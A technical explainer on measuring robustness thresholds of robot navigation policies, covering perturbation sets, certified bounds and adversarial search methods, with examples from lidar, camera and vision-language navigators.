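# Measuring how far a navigation agent's inputs can change before its decision does

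## Navigation policies, input perturbations and robustness thresholds

Embodied navigation is the task of moving a real or simulated robot through unfamiliar surroundings towards a goal, using input from its sensors. That input can change because dust collects on a lens, a laser range-finder returns noisy distances, daylight fades, or an attacker sticks a printed pattern on a wall. Many of these changes do not affect where the robot goes next, but some send it through the wrong door. The robustness threshold is the size up to which no change in the input alters the robot's decision.

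Qwen (2026), a developer of vision-language models (neural networks that take in images and text together), includes a complete episode in its technical report on the navigator Qwen-RobotNav. An episode is one run from the starting point to the final stop. In this one, the navigator was instructed to enter an open space, go through the door on the right and wait just past a black doormat. The run took eight steps. At each step, the navigator received camera views to the front, right, back and left and a history of earlier frames, and had to determine how much of the instruction was already done and where to move next.

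Suppose low sun washes out part of the image at the step where the right-hand door comes into view, but the door hasn't moved. If the robot still turns towards it, the glare was harmless at that step. If the robot instead carries on across the room, its cameras will show different walls at the next step, which will affect its next movement, and it may never reach the doormat.

A robot's *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot receives to its next action. The *observation* is everything the policy receives at one step: camera images, distances, the robot's own position and the instruction. A *perturbation* is a change to the observation while the true surroundings stay the same. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025), a survey of attacks on navigation agents and defences against them, writes the perturbed observation as V′ = V + δ and describes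 the harm as a switch from the command c to another command c′. In the survey, δ comes from an attacker, and people usually cannot notice it. The same formula also covers noise, wear and weather, which can be plainly visible.

### Three kinds of policy

The smallest policies steer by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. *ROVER* (2025), a study of robot policies treated as black boxes, uses a TurtleBot3, a cheap wheeled robot common in research. The policy's input is 26 numbers, made up of 24 lidar distances spread over 180 degrees plus the heading and distance to the goal. The policy picks one of five turning speeds while the forward speed stays constant. It is trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The robot earns reward for facing the goal, loses some for coming close to obstacles, and receives a large bonus or penalty when the episode ends. Networks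 for this job can be tiny. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022), two hidden layers of 16 neurons each were enough.

Policies that steer from a camera are larger than those that use a ring of distances, because an image contains far more numbers. Most are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA trained one on about 72 hours of human driving. It had some 250,000 parameters (adjustable numbers set by training), and its only output was a steering command. They closed by calling for methods to verify the network's robustness. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four steering networks small enough for mathematical proof, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU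 neurons, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. The smallest network takes a colour image of 84 by 28 pixels, which still amounts to 7,056 input values. Steering networks like these output an angle rather than choosing from a list of actions, and a very small change in that angle makes no practical difference.

Navigators built on vision-language models have billions of parameters and follow written instructions. The task goes back to *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), which introduced Room-to-Room, a benchmark of instructions for navigating imagery of real buildings. In the current version, the agent moves freely instead of between fixed viewpoints. *SimpleVLN* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.7% success on this version with a 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 37.4% for the earlier 7-billion-parameter navigator NaVid. The SimpleVLN agent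 can go forward 0.25 m, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 3 m of the target. Qwen's navigator instead outputs eight waypoints, each a position and a heading. Its 4-billion-parameter version makes about five such predictions a second on a computer carried by a four-legged robot.

These large models take more than the current image as input. Hong and colleagues give theirs the instruction, the latest frame and up to eight earlier frames, so an image blurred by a smear on the lens at one step can still be in the model's memory at a later one. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports experiments in which navigators of this type react to changes in the images, the instruction and the visual memory. A perturbation could therefore enter through any of the three.

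The success rates above measure how often an agent reaches its goal on the benchmark's own images, not how much perturbation it tolerates. Two policies with equal success rates may differ widely in how much glare it takes to change their decisions.

### Defining the threshold

Write s for an observation and d for a perturbation. The robustness threshold of a policy at s is the largest e such that

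policy(s + d) = policy(s) for every d of size at most e.

This definition is demanding because it covers every perturbation. A perturbation that changes the decision is called a *counterexample*. A single counterexample of size 0.1 puts the threshold at 0.1 or below, even if no other perturbation of that size changes the decision. Each threshold also applies to only one observation. The benchmark rules in *Uni-NaVid* (2024) cap an episode at 500 steps, so one route may involve hundreds of thresholds, some high (in an empty corridor) and some low (at a junction where two doors look alike).

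The size of a perturbation is measured by a *norm*. One common norm is the largest change in any single reading. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. The equals sign also needs a definition. For a list of actions, it can mean that the same action is chosen. For a steering angle, exact equality is too strict, so Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, let the condition be either an unchanged class or a bounded change in the output.

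### A worked example

Take a robot that can only turn left or right. Its sensors show 1.0 m of clearance on the left and 0.6 m on the right. The policy scores each turn at twice the clearance on that side and picks the higher score:

- score for left: 2 × 1.0 = 2.0
- score for right: 2 × 0.6 = 1.2

The robot turns left. The *margin*, the score of the chosen action minus the score of its closest rival, is 0.8.

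Suppose each reading can be wrong by up to e metres, independently of the other. In the worst case, the left reading is e too short and the right reading is e too long. The left score then drops by 2e and the right score rises by 2e, so the margin shrinks by 4e. It reaches zero at e = 0.8/4 = 0.2 m, where the sensors show 0.8 m on both sides and both turns score 1.6. If e is smaller than 0.2 m, the left turn still scores higher.

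The threshold is different in Euclidean distance. The shortest shift that produces a tie, from (1.0, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.8), has length √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28 m. Dividing the margin by the Euclidean length of the weights gives the same figure. The margin, 2 × left − 2 × right, is 0.8 here, and the weights 2 and −2 have length √8 ≈ 2.83, so the result is 0.8/2.83 ≈ 0.28. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives the general formula for a linear rule that chooses between two options, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which yields the true threshold under exact arithmetic.

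If only one of the two sensors can fail, the robot tolerates an even larger error. The left reading alone has to fall by 0.4 m, to 0.6 m, before the scores are equal. The same policy in the same spot therefore has a threshold of 0.2, 0.28 or 0.4 m, depending on which errors are possible and how one adds them up, so a threshold means little unless its norm is also given.

At the tie, the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties, so "largest e" is a slightly awkward definition of the threshold. Elsaleh and colleagues instead define the threshold as an infimum, the boundary below which no counterexample exists. In the example, that boundary is 0.2 m however the software breaks the tie.

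The margin alone is a poor guide to the threshold. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the margin to 8, but the sensors still have to be wrong by 0.2 m each to change the decision, because the scores also change ten times as fast. With more than two actions, the runner-up may not be the first to reach the leader's score. If a third action is 1.4 points behind left and that gap can close at 8 points per metre, it would match left's score at 0.175 m, before the right turn does.

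Division works here because the scores change at the same rate everywhere. But a ReLU network follows one linear formula only within a limited region of its inputs, and the formula changes when a neuron switches on or off. The network's slope at s applies only near s, but a counterexample may lie several regions away.

### Upper bounds from testing, lower bounds from proof

Testing means trying perturbations and checking whether the decision changes. If an error of 0.21 m on both sensors changes the robot's decision to right, that is enough to show that the threshold is at most 0.21 m. Every counterexample gives an upper bound in this way, but failing to find one does not establish a lower bound. If a tester draws both errors at random, each up to 0.21 m in either direction, the decision will flip only about once in 880 draws, because only a small corner of the possible errors changes it.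 A tester who stops after a hundred draws will probably miss the failures that exist at that level. When the input is thousands of pixels instead of two distances, such corners can be practically impossible to hit by chance, so serious testing searches for failures deliberately.

A proof covers the whole set of perturbations at once. A verifier takes the network's weights and a range of inputs and computes a range that must contain the output. If every output in that range gives the same decision, none of those inputs can change it. On one of their two simulated roads, Ghalan and colleagues covered every strength of a disturbance at 133 camera positions in minutes on one graphics processor. Testing ten strengths at each position, in all combinations, would take 10^133 runs.

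A *certified radius* is a perturbation size up to which a proof shows that the decision cannot change, so it is a lower bound on the threshold. The method that produces it must be *sound*, meaning that it never declares a decision safe when a counterexample exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always answered "zero" would be sound. A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether a counterexample exists. A sound but incomplete method may fail to prove that a harmless range is safe, and its certified radius is then smaller than the threshold.

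A complete method can bound the threshold from both above and below. Elsaleh and colleagues describe the usual procedure, a binary search in which the verifier checks a perturbation size between the two bounds. A proof raises the lower bound, a counterexample reduces the upper bound, and the search repeats until the two nearly meet. This can take too long. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the faster of their two versions found the threshold for 185 of 1,000 images before the time limit. The underlying reason, noted in *CNN-Cert* (2018), is that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Many researchers therefore settle for a lower bound that can be computed quickly.

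Faster methods leave a gap between the lower and upper bounds on the robustness threshold, and the true value lies somewhere between them. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the upper bounds found by a gradient-based search on ten images of digits were 1.5 to 5 times the proven lower bounds. The factor fell below 1.5 only for networks trained to be provably robust. A reader given only the upper bound could therefore overestimate a policy's robustness several times over, or could reject an adequate policy if given only the lower bound.

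### The same decision and the right decision

A robustness threshold measures how far the input can change before a policy departs from its original decision, not whether either decision is correct or safe. In the worked example, if the goal lies to the right, the original left turn was already wrong, and a wide threshold means only that the policy keeps turning left under larger perturbations. A change of decision isn't necessarily dangerous, because a narrow robot may fit through the 0.6 m gap too.

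Raising a policy's robustness threshold is an improvement only up to a point, because a faulty reading of 0.8 m gives the policy the same input as a correct reading from a box 0.8 m away. A policy that does not respond to false readings therefore also fails to respond to true ones of the same size. For example, a lidar policy whose decision no half-metre error could change would be slow to react to an obstacle that really had moved half a metre closer.

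Wang and colleagues write that safety in this field is generally understood as a model's ability to withstand perturbations. That usage suits a survey of attacks, where the original decision is presumed good. It is too broad for someone deciding whether to deploy a robot in a hospital corridor, who needs separate evidence that the robot's decisions are sound when its inputs are unperturbed.

### The gap that the 2025 survey named

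In Section 6.4 of the survey, part of the chapter on future directions, Wang and colleagues write that current research "lacks a systematic approach to the verification of embodied navigation". They suggest measuring the range of input perturbations that do not affect the model's output, to establish what they call robustness thresholds. They also propose computing theoretical bounds under different conditions, to guide safety research and compare systems. The section is one paragraph long, contains no method and cites no earlier attempts.

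Such attempts did exist. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already applied certified bounds to a policy for avoiding pedestrians, and Amir and colleagues had run a verifier on their lidar networks. The survey's complaint is more defensible if the emphasis is on "systematic". Tolerances measured in metres of lidar error, pixel brightness and fog density have no common scale, and there is no obvious way to measure how much a reworded instruction has changed.

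## Choosing the perturbations and deciding what counts as the same decision

Before calculating a threshold, a tester has to choose the perturbation set (the changes allowed to the input) and decide how far the output may move before it counts as a new decision.

### Pixels, camera angles and patches

The simplest perturbation set for a camera lets every pixel change independently by up to the same amount. Everett, Lütjens and How, in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a shared limit makes sense for images because all the values have the same scale, for example 0 to 255. A limit of 8 on that scale covers faint sensor noise and the almost invisible changes an attacker might compute.

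Most camera mishaps, though, change some pixels a lot. If a knock turns a camera sideways by 1 degree, and its image is 640 pixels wide and spans 90 degrees, the middle of the picture shifts by about 5.6 pixels (320 × tan 1°). Where a black door frame meets a white wall, that shift turns some pixels from nearly 0 to nearly 255. A limit shared by all pixels and large enough to allow this would allow almost any image, so only a policy that always made the same decision would pass.

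It is better to put the limit on the camera angle itself. The perturbation set then contains only the images that the camera would produce at angles of up to, say, 2 degrees either way. The threshold is in degrees, so a technician can compare it with the play in the camera mount. However, someone has to model how the image changes with the angle, including the strip of room that comes into view at one edge. The result also applies only to the type of movement modeled, so a limit on sideways rotation does not cover a camera that tips forward.

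Sometimes a physical limit leaves so few cases that a tester can try them all. Everett and colleagues tested a network that plays the video game Pong, using a simulated attacker that moved the ball down by a whole number of pixels. They ran the network on every position the limit allowed. A limit of 7 pixels, for example, allows eight positions, including the original one.

A patch set allows any change inside a small region and none outside it. It represents a sticker on a wall or a smudge on the lens. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that feeds navigation agents corrupted inputs, imitates the smudge with a black circle in the middle of the frame. The circle cut the success rates of NaVid and Uni-NaVid, which navigate by camera alone, by roughly 13% on one set of instructions. Patches can't represent changes to the whole frame, such as dim light or motion blur,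 and a single patch also can't represent drops of water scattered across the lens.

A smudge on the lens covers the same number of pixels wherever the robot goes, but a sticker in the scene covers more as the robot approaches. In the 640-pixel camera above, a sticker 20 cm wide is 16 pixels wide from 4 m away and 64 from 1 m. A test that limits patch size in pixels therefore covers a given sticker only down to some distance, which the tester should state.

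Jiang and colleagues grade their camera and depth corruptions from 0 to 1 and test at 0.5 or 0.6 by default. This scale is convenient for ranking agents under one corruption, but flare at 0.5 and blur at 0.5 are not comparable, and neither value is a quantity that anyone could measure on a robot.

A policy that passes each perturbation set separately may still fail when the changes occur together. The robot in the earlier two-sensor example tolerated only half as large an error when both sensors could be wrong. Testing a policy for a tilted camera in a dim corridor therefore requires a set that includes both changes at once.

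### A separate limit for each reading

A lidar policy may receive distances, angles and speeds in one list, so using one limit for how much each input can change mixes units. For example, Everett and colleagues applied the same limit to all four inputs in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole. A limit of 0.075 lets the cart position change by 7.5 cm and the pole angle by 4.3 degrees, which is over a third of the 12-degree tilt that ends the run. An attack of that size cut the average score from 200 to 105, but the score alone is not enough to identify which input caused the drop.

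Their method also accepts a separate limit for each input. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the changes to the individual readings, the set contains every perturbation with

|dᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every reading i.

Setting an input's perturbation limit to zero treats that input as exact. In their pedestrian simulation, Everett and colleagues allowed errors only in the other agent's measured x and y position, and treated its velocity, both agents' sizes and the robot's goal as exact. Assuming exact velocity would probably be too optimistic on a real robot, because tracking software often estimates velocity from successive positions, so position errors also cause velocity errors.

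Random sensor noise often follows a bell curve, which extends indefinitely, so no finite perturbation limit covers every error. Everett and colleagues suggest setting the limit at 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation from the sensor's datasheet, to cover the worst case "with 95% confidence".

That works for one reading, but the confidence drops when there are several. Amir and colleagues gave their robot seven lidar beams. If each beam stays within its limit 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all seven do so in only

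0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

of scans. In the other 30%, at least one reading lies outside the set, and a proof about the set does not apply. With the 24 beams of the robot in *ROVER*, the joint figure is 29%. The pedestrian simulation had just two uncertain coordinates, for which it would still be about 90%.

To cover all seven beams in 95% of scans, each beam needs a coverage of 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%. If the errors follow a bell curve, that means a limit of about 2.7σ instead of 2σ, or about 3.1σ with 24 beams. The 2.7σ limit works even if the errors are correlated, because each beam has about a 0.7% chance of exceeding it, so the chance that at least one of the seven does is at most seven times that, just under 5%.

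Finding σ can be harder than calculating the limit from it. Everett and colleagues write that datasheets routinely provide σ, and some do. Hokuyo, a maker of laser range-finders, lists a σ below 30 mm and an accuracy of ±40 mm for its UST-10LX. Taking σ as 30 mm, the 2.7σ limit is 81 mm. If the ±40 mm describes a constant offset, which averaging repeated scans would not remove, adding it raises the limit to 121 mm, about twice the 60 mm that the 2σ rule gives.

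ROBOTIS lists no σ for the LDS-01, a lidar for the TurtleBot3. It gives an accuracy of ±15 mm and a precision of ±10 mm for distances under 0.5 m, and ±5% and ±3.5% beyond that. These figures can't be multiplied by 2.7 because the specifications don't include how often errors exceed them. A cautious tester can add the two, which gives 25 mm at close range and 8.5% farther out, and check the sum against recorded scans. The tester should also check which sensor the robot carries, because the LDS-03 replaced the LDS-02 in 2025, according to ROBOTIS's *LDS-03* page.

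Limits set as a multiple of σ don't cover the errors caused by a glass door, where the sensor may return no reading or the distance to the wall behind the door. Jiang and colleagues imitated missing readings by deleting parts of the depth image, and the success rate of the navigator ETPNav fell from 56% to 37%. For lidar, a counterpart of the patch would suit these errors better, for example by letting any two beams take any value while the rest stay within their limits.

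### Reworded instructions

The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much an instruction has changed. Replacing "left" with "right" changes one word and reverses the route, while a complete rewrite may keep the same meaning. The practical solution is to test the agent on a finite list of rewordings that keep the meaning. A tester can try every one, but the results guarantee nothing about sentences outside the list. The test gives the share of rewordings that leave the decision unchanged, rather than a threshold for how far the instruction can change.

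For *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a list of this kind. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four versions of each of 200 navigation instructions: one in the same style, one terse, one colloquial and one that described the landmarks differently. Software rejected any version that changed the order of lefts and rights. The same model then judged whether each version kept the original meaning, with 90 control pairs hidden among the 800 rewordings. It judged all the controls correctly and objected to one rewording, in which "white flowers" had become "pale blooms". Using one model as both writer and judge is a weakness, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, because the model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

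AwareVLN, one of the tested navigators, succeeded on 59% of the original instructions and on 61% to 63% of the first three kinds of rewording, but on only 50% of the instructions with new landmark descriptions. NaVid's success rate fell more, by 22% to 26%, when Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite instructions in a professional or formal style, with many rare synonyms.

Success rates can also hide changed decisions. Peng and colleagues' own navigator succeeded about as often on the rewordings (24% to 28%) as on the originals (27%), yet its paths matched the reference routes less closely under all four styles. A stricter measure requires success on both wordings of a pair. *Fly as Instructed* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for a drone that succeeded on 80.6% of single instructions but on both wordings in only 38.2% of pairs. Part of that gap must come from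 harder instructions or harder wordings in the pairs. If the drone had succeeded on 80.6% of each set of wordings, it would have succeeded on both in at least 61% of pairs, even if it never failed both wordings of the same pair.

An agent that ignored its instructions would pass any test of rewording, so Peng and colleagues also reversed the first turn in 82 instructions, which should change the agent's decision. AwareVLN followed the original turn in 91.5% of cases but the reversed turn in only 43.9%.

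### When two outputs count as the same

When a policy picks from a list of actions, the strictness of the same-action rule depends on how much those actions differ. Amir and colleagues' robot can move 5 cm forward or turn 30 degrees left or right, so every switch matters. Everett and colleagues' simulated robot has 11 headings spaced 6 degrees apart, and a tester might reasonably accept a switch to a neighbouring heading.

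Some verification work adds a slack, a minimum margin by which a rival action's score must win before it counts. Amir and colleagues used a slack to compare networks whose scores had different ranges, and set it higher than 75% of the gaps they observed between the scores of the best and second-best actions. For a robustness threshold, the slack should be zero. The robot carries out the winning action however narrow the lead, so ignoring narrow wins can make the threshold look larger than it is.

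For a policy that outputs a heading, the way to set the tolerance is to start from its physical effect. A robot that drives straight with a heading error drifts sideways by the distance times the sine of the error:

2 m × sin 3° ≈ 0.10 m.

Suppose a robot 50 cm wide has to pass through an 80 cm doorway 2 m ahead. If it aims at the middle, it has 15 cm to spare on each side. If we keep 5 cm of that as a safety margin, its heading can be off by about 3 degrees.

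The right distance is how far the robot travels before a later decision corrects the error. A robot that moves at half a metre per second and decides five times a second covers 10 cm between decisions, so a single 3-degree error puts it only 5 mm off course. But a smear on the lens may skew every decision in the same direction, so the full 2 m is safer for lasting perturbations.

An error in the angle of the front wheels has a larger effect than the same error in heading, because it bends the path into a curve. On a small car-like robot with 30 cm between its axles, 3 degrees of extra steering moves the robot about 35 cm sideways over 2 m.

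Many newer policies output several actions at a time, known as an action chunk. The drone policy of Zhou and colleagues produces four, each a change in position and in yaw, the direction the drone faces. A tolerance on each action separately is misleading because the errors can add up, so it makes more sense to compare the paths that the chunks from the original and perturbed inputs would produce. Suppose a ground robot turns and then drives 25 cm, four times over. If every turn is 1 degree too far left, the robot ends up 4.4 cm off its path and faces 4 degrees off course. If the errors alternate between left and right, it ends up less than 1 cm off and faces the right way.

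*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) compares whole paths of simulated robot arms. It uses the Fréchet distance, which is the largest gap between two paths when you move along both from start to finish at speeds chosen to keep that gap as small as possible. Of 9,320 pairs of runs, 7,182 violated the expected relation with a tolerance of 0.1 m, 4,510 with 0.2 m and 2,300 with 0.3 m. Some of the pairs tested changes that should alter the path, such as "don't pick the apple". The three tolerances were near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of distances from a preliminary analysis. Choosing a tolerance this way largely fixes the failure rate in advance, which basing it on the width of a doorway would not do.

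The tolerance must also exceed the policy's own variation. Some policies draw random numbers while generating actions, so their output can differ between two runs on the same input. The tester can use the same random numbers in every run or first measure how much the output varies across repeated runs on each unperturbed input.

Other navigators choose a waypoint and leave the driving to a conventional controller. The natural rule is to count the decision as the same if the waypoint stays within some distance of the original, such as 25 cm. Peng and colleagues let their policy choose from numbered candidates, which it generates afresh from the current view. Candidate 3 may be a different place once the image changes, so the comparison should use positions in the room instead of candidate numbers. Distance alone isn't enough, since two points 20 cm apart can lie on opposite sides of a wall.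 If the perturbation affects the depth readings, the controller's map also changes, so the robot may take another path to the same waypoint.

### A specification for one indoor robot

The specification below is for the seven-beam TurtleBot3 policy of Amir and colleagues and uses the error figures ROBOTIS gives for the LDS-01. The limits on the two goal inputs are example values, because the right limits depend on how the robot tracks its own position.

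| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Seven lidar distances, bearing to the goal, distance to the goal |
| Lidar distance under 0.5 m | ±25 mm |
| Lidar distance of 0.5 m or more | ±8.5% |
| Order of processing | Add the error first, then cap the reading at 1 m, as the policy expects |
| Lowest possible reading | 0.135 m, the distance from the lidar to the robot's own edge |
| Bearing to the goal | ±3 degrees |
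| Distance to the goal | ±5% |
| Size of a perturbation | The largest ratio of any change to its limit |
| Same decision | The same one of the three actions, with no slack |
| Not covered | Glass, missing readings, a lidar that has shifted on its mount |

Dividing each change by its limit removes the units, so millimetres and degrees can share a scale. A threshold of 0.6 means the robot's action at that observation stays the same under simultaneous errors of up to 15 mm on close beams, 5.1% on farther ones, 1.8 degrees in the bearing and 3% in the goal distance. A threshold below 1 means errors within the specified limits can change the action.

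The 25 mm limit still needs a check on the actual robot. Subtracting the 15 mm offset leaves 10 mm for random scatter, and the scatter stays within 10 mm on all seven beams in 95% of scans only if σ is at most 3.7 mm. A tester can measure σ by parking the robot at a known distance in front of a wall and recording a few thousand scans.

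## Searching for a perturbation that changes the decision

After fixing the perturbation set and the rule for what counts as the same decision, a tester can search for perturbations that change the decision. The size of the smallest one found is an upper bound on the robustness threshold, and a better search tightens that bound.

Counterexamples are often larger than necessary, but a tester can shrink them. The robot with 1.0 m of clearance on the left and 0.6 m on the right had a threshold of 0.2 m. Suppose a test makes its left reading 0.30 m too short and its right reading 0.25 m too long. The robot turns right, so the threshold is at most 0.30 m. If the tester then scales both errors down together, the robot keeps turning right until they are about 73% of their original size, when the larger error is 0.22 m. This takes a few extra runs of the policy and lowers the upper bound from 50%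 to 9% above the true threshold.

### Random sampling

The simplest search draws perturbations at random from the set. If a fraction p of them changes the decision, n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If none of 3,000 random perturbations changes the decision, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a random one doing so is below about 0.1%. That is, if the true rate were higher than 0.1%, all 3,000 would leave the decision unchanged less than 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million random perturbations with no change in the decision.

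A 0.1% rate of changed decisions can still matter. If a robot decides five times a second and the noise is new each time, one decision changes every 200 seconds on average. The result also holds only for the observation and the type of noise tested. For example, a test with independent errors on each lidar beam is a poor predictor of what happens when the lidar shifts on its mount, because the shift skews all the beams together.

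Even a very low rate does not rule out a rare worst case. For the two-sensor robot, 3,000 draws with an error limit of 0.205 m have a 41% chance of missing every error that changes the decision. If that happens, the tester might overestimate the threshold by at least 5 mm.

For a camera, the mistake can be far larger. Suppose a policy's margin depends equally on 7,056 image values, the input size of the smallest steering network described earlier. In the worst case, every value changes by the full limit and pushes the margin the same way, so the total is 7,056 times the limit on a single value. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their total has a standard deviation of only about 48 times the limit. Even if the limit were ten times the threshold, a random draw would change the decision only if it landed more than 14 standard deviations from the average, which practically never happens. Random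 sampling could therefore make this policy look ten times as robust as it is.

### Raising the severity step by step

Another approach is to choose one corruption, such as blur, and increase its strength in steps until the decision changes. If the corruption depends on a single quantity, this covers the whole perturbation set except for the strengths between steps. The tester should check every step, starting with the weakest, because a decision can change at one strength and change back at a higher one. Corruptions with a random part, such as the position of drops on a lens, must be sampled many times at each strength.

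Navigation benchmarks have used severity scales for years, but to compare whole episodes rather than single decisions. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested agents under seven corruptions of the camera image and four of the robot's movement. Five of the image corruptions had five levels of severity, and the published results cover levels 3 and 5. One agent, which used a camera to reach given coordinates, succeeded in 99% of episodes without corruption. Defocus lowered this to 95% at level 3 and 76% at level 5. Spatter, which imitates dirt and droplets on the lens, lowered it to 38% at level 3 and 35% at level 5. Most of the drop from spatter therefore occurs by level 3, but results from two levels are too few to show where.

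*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) reports a test that gradually adds changes to a simulated house's appearance, such as new lighting, objects and surfaces, while keeping the navigation problem the same. The success rate of an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, fell from 94% to 29%. Another agent stayed near its original rate until late in the sequence. Results also varied by house. With all the changes in place, the PPO agent still succeeded 79% of the time in one house, while no agent exceeded 50% in another. Because each step adds a different kind of change, the number of steps an agent withstands does not measure how large a change it can tolerate.

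NavTrust, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, covers more kinds of input, with eight camera corruptions, four depth corruptions and five kinds of change to the instruction. Of the seven agents tested, three follow instructions and four look for a named object. The sensor corruptions were applied only at their default strengths, so the main results do not show how strong a corruption must be before an agent's behaviour starts to change.

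The rankings depend heavily on which sensor is corrupted. VLFM, an object-finding agent that builds a map from depth readings, kept 94% of its clean success rate on average under camera corruptions, the best result of the seven. But random noise in the depth readings cut its success rate from 50% to zero. The same noise cut the success rate of another object-finder, L3MVN, from 50% to 2%, but that of WMNav only from 55% to 49%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WMNav suffers less because its vision-language model works from colour images and the system uses depth only to locate things. Rounding the depth values barely affected VLFM, which still succeeded 49% of the time.

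The benchmark varies the strength of one instruction corruption, which masks less important words. At a masking level of 50%, success fell by 12% for NaVid, 21% for Uni-NaVid and 28% for ETPNav. At 100%, all three navigated almost at random.

### Searching with gradients

A tester with access to a network's weights can calculate its gradient, which is how fast the margin changes as each input changes. For the two-sensor robot, the gradient directly gives the worst combination of errors. In a larger network the gradient varies with the inputs, so the tester has to recalculate it during the search. The search may still stop at a counterexample larger than the threshold, or find none. On small networks, exact verification can show by how much the search missed the threshold.

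Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Attack*, used gradients to find one fixed pattern that disrupts an agent when added to every frame. On one set of simulated buildings, such patterns cut a camera agent's success rate from 83% to 1% and a depth agent's from 92% to 5%. They tested only one pattern size for each sensor. The paper also gives a formula for the share of observations at which a policy's action stays the same, which is very close to what is needed to find a threshold. However, it reports only rewards, success rates and path efficiency, not that share.

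### Searching without gradients

Many navigators run on models whose weights are not public. A tester can still search by trying perturbations, watching the outputs and keeping the ones that work. Li and Jiang (2026) did this in *AdvNav* with smooth patterns that look like haze or dust on the lens. They counted how often an agent failed instructions it had completed with clean images. HAMT, a navigator trained for the task, failed 50% of these instructions. MapGPT, which uses a general-purpose model to choose its moves, failed 66% with Qwen3-VL and 87% with GPT-4V.

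On a smaller sample of instructions for HAMT, Li and Jiang compared what the search learned from each attempt:

| Information guiding the search | Completed instructions that then failed |
|---|---|
| None (random search) | 23.4% |
| Final distance to the goal and path efficiency | 30.9% |
| Action probabilities at each step | 45.7% |
| Both | 47.9% |

The action probabilities help the search because they show a decision weakening before it changes. At each step, the search computes the difference between the probability of the correct action and that of the most likely wrong one. When the agent's original choice is correct, this difference is the margin, measured in probabilities. A tester looking for thresholds can use the same difference with the agent's original action in place of the correct one.

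A longer search with more candidate patterns raised the failure rate from 36% to 47%, after which further searching made no difference. That plateau applies only to haze-like patterns. Among the other perturbations that Li and Jiang tried, a black patch made HAMT fail 39% of the time and a change in brightness only 8%, so testing brightness alone would have made HAMT seem very robust. MapGPT with Qwen3-VL failed less often with the patch (18%) than with the brightness change (49%).

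The 3/n rule does not apply when a guided search finds nothing, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones. The tester can report only the method, the number of attempts and the largest perturbation size tried.

A guided search can also make an agent look worse than it is. This one tries up to 200 patterns per instruction, so an agent whose output varies between runs has many chances to fail by luck. If an agent fails 2% of the time by chance, it has a 98% probability of failing at least once in 200 attempts, even if the patterns have no effect. The remedy is to rerun the clean input and the apparent counterexample several times each.

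### One pattern for many scenes

A smear on the lens stays in place while the scene changes, so a tester may want a single perturbation that works on many images. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, looked for such perturbations for a small rover that follows a track marked with coloured tape. They grouped 16,048 camera images by appearance and by the rover's movement, then took one image from each of 51 groups. They searched for a few small noisy spots that covered as few pixels as possible while causing the largest average change in steering over the 51 images.

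The search placed the spots using an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the image influences the output. In the median run, 70% of the patterns found this way made the simulated rover leave the track, compared with 54% for an unguided search. Without the map, searching on all 51 images gave 57.5% and searching on single images gave 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A single-image search is still the natural choice for finding the threshold at one observation, because a pattern that has to work on every image may be larger than that observation requires.

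Sohail and colleagues then tried 60 of the patterns, half of which had caused failures in simulation, on the physical rover. They compared each physical run with two simulated ones, for a total of 120 comparisons. The real rover left the track in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulated one did, and in 28 of the 59 where the simulated one stayed on. The physical track had tighter turns, which may explain some of these 28 failures. For this rover, a failure in simulation was strong evidence of a real one, but a simulated run without failure did not reliably predict that the real rover would stay on the track.

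### Noise added after the decision

Some robustness tests do not perturb the policy's input. *Embodied-Navigator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks a pixel in one of four camera views as its next destination. The system looks up the depth at that pixel, converts the pixel to a point in the room and passes that point to a conventional controller.

To test robustness to depth errors, Feng and colleagues multiplied the depth of the chosen pixel by a random factor averaging 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the success rate fell from 66.2% to 65.3%, and with 0.2 it fell to 63.4%. At the higher setting, the average depth error is 16%, or about half a metre for a destination 3 m away. If the robot could not go to the new point, the simulator moved the point to the nearest place the robot could go.

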